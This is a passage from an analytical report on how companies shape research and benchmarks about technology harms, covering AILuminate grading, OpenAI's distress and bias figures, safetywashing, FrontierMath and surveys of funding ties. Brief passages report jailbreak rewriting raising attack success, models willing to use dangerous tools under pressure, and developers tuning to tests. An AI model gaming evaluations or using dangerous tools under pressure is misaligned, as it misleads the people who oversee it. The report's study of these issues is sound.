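| Memes in languages other than English | Annotators in more languages cost more | Poor moderation in those languages is harder to see |
| Sexual imagery | Consent is difficult, and the material can distress annotators | Sexual abuse on the platform gets less attention |
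| Deepfakes from the internet, in the released test | Facebook may not have had the rights | Detection looks more reliable |
| What the platform recommends | Only the platform has the records | Attention stays on users instead of the ranking software |

Copyright and consent are a convincing practical explanation for Facebook's decision to hire thousands of actors, because copying videos from YouTube would have been far cheaper. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told Engadget that the company was interested in the kinds of videos people share on platforms like its own, so it copied their amateur style. In that case, the company's interest made the data more realistic.

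Copyright and consent do not explain why none of the datasets covered recommendations. Facebook could have published how many views each type of hateful meme received, and how many of those came from its recommendations, without releasing the memes. All three projects treat harm as something users post and software should catch, a framing that is convenient for platforms. But most academic datasets of hate speech share this framing, because researchers can collect posts and cannot see how a platform ranks them. The published accounts do not show that Google or Facebook chose this framing to avoid scrutiny.

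### The benefits of open release

Kirk and colleagues could test Facebook's models on memes from Pinterest because Facebook had published the models along with its meme dataset. Jigsaw also released about two million comments for one of its competitions, so other researchers could study the data and build their own tools. But outsiders cannot relabel the sample behind Meta's prevalence figures using a different definition of hate.

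Facebook also published unflattering results about its technology. It announced the 65.18 percent instead of advertising the 82.56 percent, and called deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem". Its researchers entered the contest, though they were ineligible for a prize, and their final entry failed to run properly on the hidden test.

Openness can make a company's work look worse than its competitors'. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own tests for bias. They warn against concluding that it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. In one comparison on real-world hate speech, Perspective did poorly but still better than the academic models.

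## Safety benchmarks written or funded by AI developers

Companies that sell chatbots have often helped write the safety tests their products are scored on, and a low score reflects on them. In Facebook's deepfake contest, low scores reflected on the teams that entered. AI developers helped build the industry's main shared safety benchmark, publish their own figures on distressed users and political bias, and decide which dangers to test for before a release. Even so, their own models have not always scored highest.

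### AILuminate, the industry's shared test

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, an American non-profit whose board includes academics and both large and small companies. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of requests in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation, hate and unqualified medical advice, and counts the replies that break the benchmark's rules.

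*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a working group open to anyone agreed on the benchmark's design by consensus. The paper's first author worked at NVIDIA, and the working group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford and TU Eindhoven. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have also taken part, along with universities and civil society groups. Rival companies can check each other, since Google gains nothing from a rule that favors Meta, but they all benefit from a test that makes chatbots in general look safe.

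Some of the definitions are lenient. A chatbot may give medical, legal or financial advice as long as it adds a disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is right. A reply that gave a wrong drug dose would pass if it also suggested seeing a doctor. Checking accuracy would require experts in every field, and Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice as outside the benchmark's scope. The benchmark also excludes social bias. Each test consists of one message and one reply, so long conversations are not covered either.

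MLCommons bought 24,000 prompts, mainly from three suppliers. Half are for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. The official prompts are secret. The grader is a group of AI models whose verdicts MLCommons combines, and people check a small sample of the verdicts. MLCommons also keeps the grader's details secret, because a developer could otherwise attach the same grader to its chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whose models do the grading. The models considered for the grader included safety filters made by Meta, Google and NVIDIA. MLCommons used several models partly so that no single one could favour its own developer's chatbot.

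The official prompts are also not fully secret, because MLCommons has to send them to a developer's computers to test a model that runs only there. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail, and MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to swap in.

### What a relative grade hides

A chatbot's overall AILuminate grade depends on how its share of violating replies compares with a reference rate. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that anyone can download with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. A chatbot with at most half the reference rate gets "Very Good", up to one and a half times the rate gets "Good", up to three times gets "Fair", and anything higher gets "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, which is no more than 0.1 percent violating replies.

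Suppose a chatbot gives violating replies to 192 of the 12,000 official prompts, or 1.6 percent. Its grade depends on how well the small downloadable models perform that year.

| Reference system's violation rate | Chatbot's violation rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.6 | Fair |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.8 | Good |
| 4% | 1.6% | 0.4 | Very Good |

The chatbot behaves identically in all three rows. If the whole industry became less careful, the grades could stay the same or even improve. The companies being tested also supply the standard for comparison, since most of the small models on the published list came from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

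The overall grade also gives every category equal weight. A chatbot that helped with 60 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and had no other violations would have an overall violation rate of 0.5 percent. If the reference rate were 2 percent, the chatbot would be graded "Very Good". Readers would see the problem only if they checked the separate grade for weapons.

There are decent reasons to grade systems against a reference system. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable number of violations, and Ghosh and colleagues expect the standard to rise as small models improve. The grader also tends to mark harmless replies as unsafe, but it does the same to the reference system, so comparing the two cancels out much of the error. MLCommons warns that a good grade means a system is as low-risk as the reference, "not that it is risk free".

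### Who appears in the results

The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems, most of them from 2024.

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 (two sizes), Phi 3.5 Mini, two Mistral models with output moderation |
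| Fair | The same two Mistral models without moderation |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

Companies that helped build the test did not always get the highest grades. Google's flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got a lower grade than its small Gemma model, and neither of Meta's models got above "Good". The only model graded "Poor" came from a non-profit, and MLCommons had included it as a control because it was older and had less safety training. The grades also depend on what counts as the product, since adding an output filter raised both Mistral models by a grade.

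The missing systems are more of a concern. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to be included, and companies could also stay out. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, made by xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified but were left out because their makers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. NVIDIA also employed the first author of the benchmark's main paper. MLCommons deserves credit for naming the missing systems, which lets readers see some of the selection, but readers still cannot see the scores.

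Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. Gemma 2 9B scored "Very Good" in English but only "Good" in French. Because the grades are relative to a reference, this could mean that Gemma is less safe in French or that the French reference was better.

MLCommons has now benchmarked 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good", but that every model did worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. In a side study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised a prompt's success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of automatic rewriting, so the ordinary test is a poor guide to how a model would handle a determined attacker. But MLCommons limits its jailbreak test, still a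 draft, to downloadable models and removes their names from the report, as it does for all unfinished benchmarks. Buyers therefore see results for named models only on the easier test.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announced a follow-up programme backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. The plans include a simple risk label for non-specialists and practice tests that developers can use while tuning their models. Carmakers improved their results on the European driving cycle by practising on the test in much the same way. AILuminate has protections the driving cycle lacked, including secret questions and a possible permanent ban for developers who tune a chatbot to refuse whole topics on the test. These should slow tuning to the test, but a developer that practises on 12,000 similar prompts can still raise its grade faster than it makes its product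 safer.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company. OpenAI defined those signs with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also announced that an update to GPT-5 had made ChatGPT's replies to these users much better.

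| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with signs of it | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| The same share of 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Acceptable replies on a hard test, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies on a hard test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in unacceptable replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

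OpenAI gave the percentages but not the number of people they represented. Its chief executive had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so journalists calculated that 0.15 percent meant more than a million people a week. OpenAI also reported shares of messages, which were even smaller. But unlike Meta's prevalence reports, its announcement included the share of users, which a company that only wanted to look good would have been unlikely to volunteer.

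The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, to about 62 million, if they are different users each week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method could change the estimates considerably. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would make up 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the psychosis column. The software could also miss people who hide their distress. The figures do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since any service with 800 million users will include many who are already in crisis.

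The claimed improvement is harder to assess. On the hard test for psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable replies fell by 89 percent, from 73 to 8 percent. OpenAI estimated a 65 percent reduction in real conversations. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer unacceptable replies. These figures could all be right, because they use different conversations and starting points, but a reader who remembers only that acceptable replies rose from 27 to 92 percent will expect too much. If OpenAI had picked test conversations because its existing model failed on them, almost any new model would have looked better.

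The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. That is normal for such judgments, but it means that differences between scores in the 90 to 100 percent range depend heavily on whose opinion the automatic grader copies. OpenAI did not publish the conversations or the grader. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, complained in the *New York Times* that the company also gave no earlier rates of distress for comparison.

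OpenAI's conflict of interest is strongest in measuring emotional attachment, because people who feel attached to a chatbot tend to use it more. OpenAI counted only heightened attachment, such as a bond that comes at the expense of a user's family or work. A broader definition would have included more people, but it might also have treated ordinary enjoyment as a symptom.

Later outside tests cover some of the same topics but don't check these figures. AILuminate would miss most of the problem, because encouraging a delusion is not one of its hazards and a single message rarely reveals a delusion. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, simulated 48,540 longer conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 kinds of behaviour, using an AI grader that agreed with most human experts in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed. Emotional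 support was a common strength, but the models avoided undesirable behaviour only 53 percent of the time overall, and the best and worst were almost 39 points apart. The users were simulated and the situations were chosen to reveal problems, so the 53 percent, like OpenAI's 92 percent, does not measure how often models behave well in real use. The only way to check the weekly rates is to give outsiders access to a sample of real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

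### Two tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Both had a commercial reason to look neutral, because a presidential order in July had required US agencies to buy only AI models free of ideological bias.

To test for political bias, OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI tested only its own models and reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than its predecessors. It published examples and a description of the method. It also disclosed that strongly worded liberal questions made the models' replies more biased than strongly worded conservative ones did.

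OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real replies showed political bias. Most ChatGPT replies are about subjects other than politics, such as recipes, homework and code. If one reply in 100 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. The test also left out web searches, where a chatbot's choice of news sources could introduce bias.

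Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. A pair of replies counted as even-handed if the chatbot made the same effort for both sides. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the replies, and also ran the test on its rivals' chatbots.

| Model | Developer | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
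| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

Gemini and Grok 4 scored higher on even-handedness than Anthropic's Claude models, even though Anthropic wrote the questions and supplied the grader. This is good evidence against simple self-favouring. With 1,350 pairs, Grok 4's one-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 could easily be chance, but Gemini's three-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably is not. Anthropic also scored how often a chatbot acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 came first by a wide margin. Anthropic could have made that more flattering result its headline, but it led with even-handedness.

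Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of the replies. Its verdicts matched Claude's 92 percent of the time, while human graders agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that the grader was biased towards Claude, although two AI models can make the same mistakes. Because Anthropic released the questions and the code, anyone can repeat the test with a different grader.

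A company could also gain a subtler advantage from how it defines bias. Anthropic had already trained Claude to treat opposing political views alike, so it was testing for a quality it had chosen to build. Google and xAI may have been aiming for much the same quality. Someone else might define bias as a departure from the facts, and by that definition a chatbot that argued equally well for a true claim and a false one would fail. Neither company's main score separates fairness from false balance, and both sell products to people on both political sides.

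### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

A company can also avoid a bad result by no longer testing for it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for identifying catastrophic risks before it releases a model. The first version, from 2023, covered four categories, including persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories. The evidence for the medium rating was thin, because GPT-4o's text was more persuasive than text by human writers in only three of 12 comparisons and no more persuasive overall.

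In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said persuasion did not fit a framework meant for severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk by restricting political campaigning with its tools, investigating covert influence operations and setting rules for how its models should behave.

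This position is consistent, and a risk that depends on how people use a model may well call for rules about use. But the change removed a safeguard, because a high enough persuasion score would have stopped a release under the old framework, while usage rules take effect only after release. A threshold of mass death or vast financial loss also suits sudden disasters better than harm that builds gradually across a society, which is probably how persuasion would cause most of its harm.

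Other organisations chose differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable alternative, which at least one competitor adopted. No public evidence shows that OpenAI acted to avoid an embarrassing score, and it had little immediate need to, since a medium rating did not prevent a release.

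### Safety scores that rise with capability

The developers in these cases wrote tests or decided what to test, but developers can also pick a published academic test that their newest model is bound to do well on. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in its title to mean presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

To find out which tests allow this, they first measured general ability. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test's scores to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, the capability score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models.

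Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings matched using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6*D* ÷ (*n*³ − *n*), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If two rankings of five models are identical except that the third and fourth are swapped, *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9.

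Tests of capability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Several safety tests did better than that.

| Test | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
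| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

Higher scores always mean safer behaviour here, so the negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability, according to the summary in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*.

A test like ETHICS suits a developer because each larger model will probably score higher even if nobody has worked on its safety. The developer can then announce progress on ethics. Sycophancy scores do not reliably improve with model size, so a company that reports them risks showing that its new model is worse than the old one.

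Academics wrote many of the tests, so the developers' conflict of interest lies in choosing which ones to report. BBQ, a widely used test of social stereotypes, has two versions. One asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. For example, it says that Maria and John both go to the gym and asks who is strong, and the correct reply is that nobody can tell. The other version supplies the answer in the text, so it tests reading comprehension. Scores on the second version correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the first. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the comprehension version as a safety result.

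A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with general capability. More capable models may repeat fewer myths, which is a benefit. Companies that can afford to train the largest models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even on a perfect test. Ren and colleagues do not seem to have chosen which benchmarks to criticize out of self-interest, since two of them helped create one of those benchmarks, ETHICS.

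Newer studies support the main finding but narrow it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Three of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI models, so developers' staff do sometimes publish findings that are awkward for the industry. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 analysis of 100 models, also linked BBQ to reasoning, but found that tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests, which AILuminate resembles, mostly did measure safety.

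Desai and colleagues found that two safety tests with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked models quite differently. This may be because safety has many sides, and they do not treat it as proof of bad design. But it lets a developer choose whichever respectable test ranks its model highest. A test's grading method also predicted its rankings better than its subject did, and the clearest divide was between tests graded by AI and all the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI graders to test for political bias, so they may have partly measured a model's skill at writing replies that such graders score highly.

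Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three such tests on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. On one of them, R-Judge, a program that labelled every case "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models. The paper also shows that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, a better score on one test seemed to go with a worse score on another (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

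A benchmark can measure safety separately from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether a model under pressure will use a dangerous tool, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most willing to use the dangerous tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet was nearly as capable and much less willing. A developer could still train a model on this test until the score was no longer a good measure of safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises that concern about the alignment tests companies report today, because outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the test. Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying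 evidence so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

Disclosure matters most when a sponsor can see a benchmark's questions. OpenAI had this access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and its funding of the benchmark was not public until it announced its o3 model in December 2024. Eriksson and colleagues note that high scores on ability tests are valuable enough that OpenAI spent an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a different benchmark.

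OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath's problems, when other models solved around 2 percent. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had most of the solutions, although it had agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI, the benchmark's creator, apologised for not insisting on telling them.

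In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI had tested a different model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But before the disclosure, readers of the December result had no way of knowing that OpenAI also owned the questions.

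## Surveys of who funds harm research and what it covers

Cases like FrontierMath show that a sponsor's role can stay hidden, but not how often that happens. To find out, researchers have reviewed hundreds of papers at a time, recording who had ties to industry and what each paper studied. In medicine, they have also counted how often the results favored the sponsor's product.

### Industry ties in social media research

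In January 2026, researchers published a survey of 295 papers about social media from leading journals. They looked for disclosable ties between authors and platform companies, meaning funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that a journal's rules require authors to declare it. They searched public data for signs of these ties, such as earlier papers written with company staff, and checked every tie by hand.

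About 49 percent of the papers, or roughly 145, had at least one author with a tie. Only 20 percent, or about 59, had a tie that was visible in the paper itself, so nearly three in five of the papers with ties gave no sign of them. Most of the ties belonged to a fairly small group of scientists who had worked with the companies for years and often served as editors and reviewers. Papers with ties also got more attention from other academics, policymakers and the press.

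The true share could be higher than 49 percent, because public data rarely include consulting fees, stock or unrestricted gifts. But an author's old grant may have had little to do with the paper. The figure also may not apply to less prominent journals, which the researchers did not examine.

Some of the researchers had already criticised the industry in the article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, so they were not neutral. But they used the journals' disclosure rules instead of a stricter standard of their own, and they declared their own links to the industry. Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that two of the researchers attended, and Microsoft had given money and computing credits to the research centre where both work.

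Missing disclosures are not necessarily deliberate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers that named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests, which suggests authors thought the money was irrelevant. They also reported that Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who received grants or fellowships, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge Meta's funding. That comparison is weaker evidence than the 2026 count, because one person can write several papers and a student with a fellowship may write none.

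Disclosure is also a problem in medicine, which has stricter rules. Mesa reports in *Most Medical Papers Didn't Disclose Industry Payments* that 81 percent of the authors examined, from 62 reports of clinical trials published in two leading journals in 2017, had failed to disclose industry payments. The social media figure is a percentage of papers rather than authors, so comparing the two doesn't show which field is worse. American drug companies have to report their payments to doctors in a public database, which makes omissions easy to find, but technology companies have no such duty for payments to academics.

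### How the 80 percent estimate works

About 80 percent of the papers in the survey probably had at least one author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. The figure is an estimate because most journals keep reviewers' names secret.

If 49 percent of papers have a tied author, about 21 percent of editors and reviewers would need ties for the share of papers with a tied author, editor or reviewer to reach 80 percent. This simplified calculation assumes that each paper has one editor and three reviewers and that ties are spread at random. About 61 percent of the papers without a tied author would then have a tied editor or reviewer.

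| Share of editors and reviewers with a tie | Papers with a tie somewhere, three evaluators each | Papers with a tie somewhere, four evaluators each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 67% |
| 20% | 74% | 79% |
| 30% | 83% | 88% |

The result is fairly sensitive to the share of evaluators with ties and to which papers those evaluators review. Editors look for reviewers who know the subject, so a scientist with industry ties may mostly review papers by others with ties. Those reviews don't raise the total, because the papers already count toward it. If the evaluators of papers without tied authors were half as likely to have a tie, the 80 percent would fall to about 67 percent.

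The 80 percent figure is also the share of papers with at least one industry tie, which can be much higher than the share of social media researchers with ties. If every paper has five authors, an editor and three reviewers, and each person has an independent 16 percent chance of a tie, 79 percent of papers will have at least one. The figure counts a paper the same way whether one reviewer had an old industry grant or all five authors are on a company's payroll. The 49 percent figure is a better guide to the industry's involvement, because the researchers counted it directly and authors have far more control over a paper than reviewers do.

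### Research on users and research on platforms

The researchers also grouped the papers into five topics by comparing their reference lists, since papers that cite the same work usually address similar questions. Industry ties were common in research on how people share misinformation but scarce in research on platform dynamics, which examines how the platform itself works and is more likely to reveal harm from its design.

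There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, but each received about half as many academic citations, so the two topics had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers got considerably more public attention overall. Interest from other scientists doesn't seem to explain why there were so many more papers on misinformation. Company funding might explain it, but so might the low cost of the research, because a psychologist can use an online questionnaire to test whether people would share a false headline.

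Access to data is another possible explanation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that outsiders can collect posts but have lacked tools for testing recommendation systems. That would push all researchers towards studying users, whoever funded them. But it doesn't explain why industry ties are particularly rare in research on platform dynamics, since scientists with contacts at a company should find it easier to get internal data. The two explanations also overlap, because companies decide which data to release.

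Researchers' own interests could produce the same pattern. Someone who already studied why people believe false claims may have attracted company funding without changing topic, which would be industrial selection. Or scientists who distrust platforms may choose to study platform design and also refuse platform money, which could produce the pattern without any company choosing whom to fund. The survey cannot distinguish these possibilities because it did not compare what each scientist studied before and after their first company grant.

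The closest thing to a reply to the survey from researchers who work with platforms came two months before it, in the dispute over the 2020 election study. González-Bailón and Lazer rejected the idea that platforms had invested in such research to clear themselves of blame. Their objection concerns motives and control, and counting ties cannot show whether it is right. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, written by their critics, argues that reviewers cannot properly assess findings if academics don't disclose their reliance on a platform's own categories.

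### What AI companies and academics study

Industry involvement is easier to see in AI research, because company researchers usually list their employer on the paper. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one industry author on 27.65 percent of papers about language processing, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Most of these papers are about what software can do rather than the harm it causes, so the figures don't measure the industry's control over harm research.

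*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that large technology companies fund a growing number of AI papers, and that these papers get more citations than unfunded papers and are more insular in the work they cite. But citations are an imperfect measure of influence over ideas, because company papers often introduce a model that other researchers then use and cite.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics that companies and academics choose. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and used an AI model to help pick out the 1,178 about safety and reliability. These made up a larger share of the companies' papers (about 18 percent) than of the universities' (13 percent). But company research increasingly concentrated on testing and training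 models before release, and by the end of the period only academics were paying attention to ethics and bias.

Both groups largely ignored what happens after models are released. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. If commercial interest were the main reason for the gap, academic papers should have covered these topics much more often. A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation for the academics, but it doesn't excuse the companies. Strauss and colleagues left out the safety documents that companies publish with new models, so they may have missed some of the companies' work.

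For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in the documents that seven American and Chinese developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025, and in papers from the top AI conferences. The developers paid attention to hate speech, illegal content, false information, and help for hackers or weapons makers, but said very little about addiction to chatbots or deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. In 2025, ten of about 18,000 conference papers concerned mental health or human thinking. Over the four years, Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

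The well-covered harms mostly come from a bad reply or a malicious user, while addiction and deskilling can result from a product working as intended. Reducing addiction and deskilling might mean encouraging people to use the product less, so companies have an obvious reason to study other harms. But Chalkidis and Søgaard also list innocent reasons. Regulation already covers discrimination and illegal content, and a tester can spot a hateful sentence in one reply, whereas lost skills show up only over months. They acknowledge that their explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions. Papers at FAccT, a conference known for critical work on technology, showed similar trends, which also suggests that company interests are not the only cause.

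Keyword searches of titles and abstracts can miss papers that use different terms, and psychologists may publish on these subjects elsewhere. OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance show that a company can measure at least one of these harms if it chooses to.

### Which harms developers report on

Reuel and colleagues looked more closely at what developers report about their own models. They gave each report 0 for a harm it did not evaluate, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result without enough detail to understand it, and 3 for a result with enough. The yearly scores below are averages of their quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

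| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | 2025 to September (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and other sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental cost | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Financial cost | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
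| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Environmental reporting fell the most. These averages partly reflect which developers released models each year, and they include only 17 models from 2022. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The industry's average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, so the decline was not steady.

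The researchers interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models. One said companies worry about toxic replies because these damage their reputation, which fits the relatively high scores for sensitive content. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are legally required. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the people interviewed were directly involved in the work.

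Comparing companies with other developers helps test whether commercial interest explains the lack of reporting. In reports issued with new models, companies and non-profits both averaged 0.56 across the seven subjects, while academic developers averaged 0.77 and governments 0.36. Non-profits have less to gain from hiding a bad result, so their low score suggests that a lack of staff and good methods accounts for much of the missing reporting. Commercial interest is a more likely explanation for environmental impact, where academic and non-profit developers had more than four times the odds of a higher score than companies did, after adjusting for other factors.

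Outside evaluators filled many of the gaps on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. They could do little to fill the gap on working conditions, which only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned. They also concentrated on popular American and Chinese models. Some of the study's researchers had helped build models it covered, and one of its lead researchers worked at Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face averaged 0.43, below both OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

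### The sponsorship effect in medicine

None of these surveys measures whether industry money changes a study's result. The best evidence on that question comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues reviewed it in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

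The main results are risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies that have a given feature by the share of other studies that have it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95 percent interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
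| Results on harm favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, and did better at blinding, or keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the favourable slant came from how researchers described their findings.

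Cochrane rated the evidence on harm as very low quality, and the interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results to nearly three times as many. So even medicine lacks a good estimate of how sponsorship relates to reported harm, though it has one for reported benefits.

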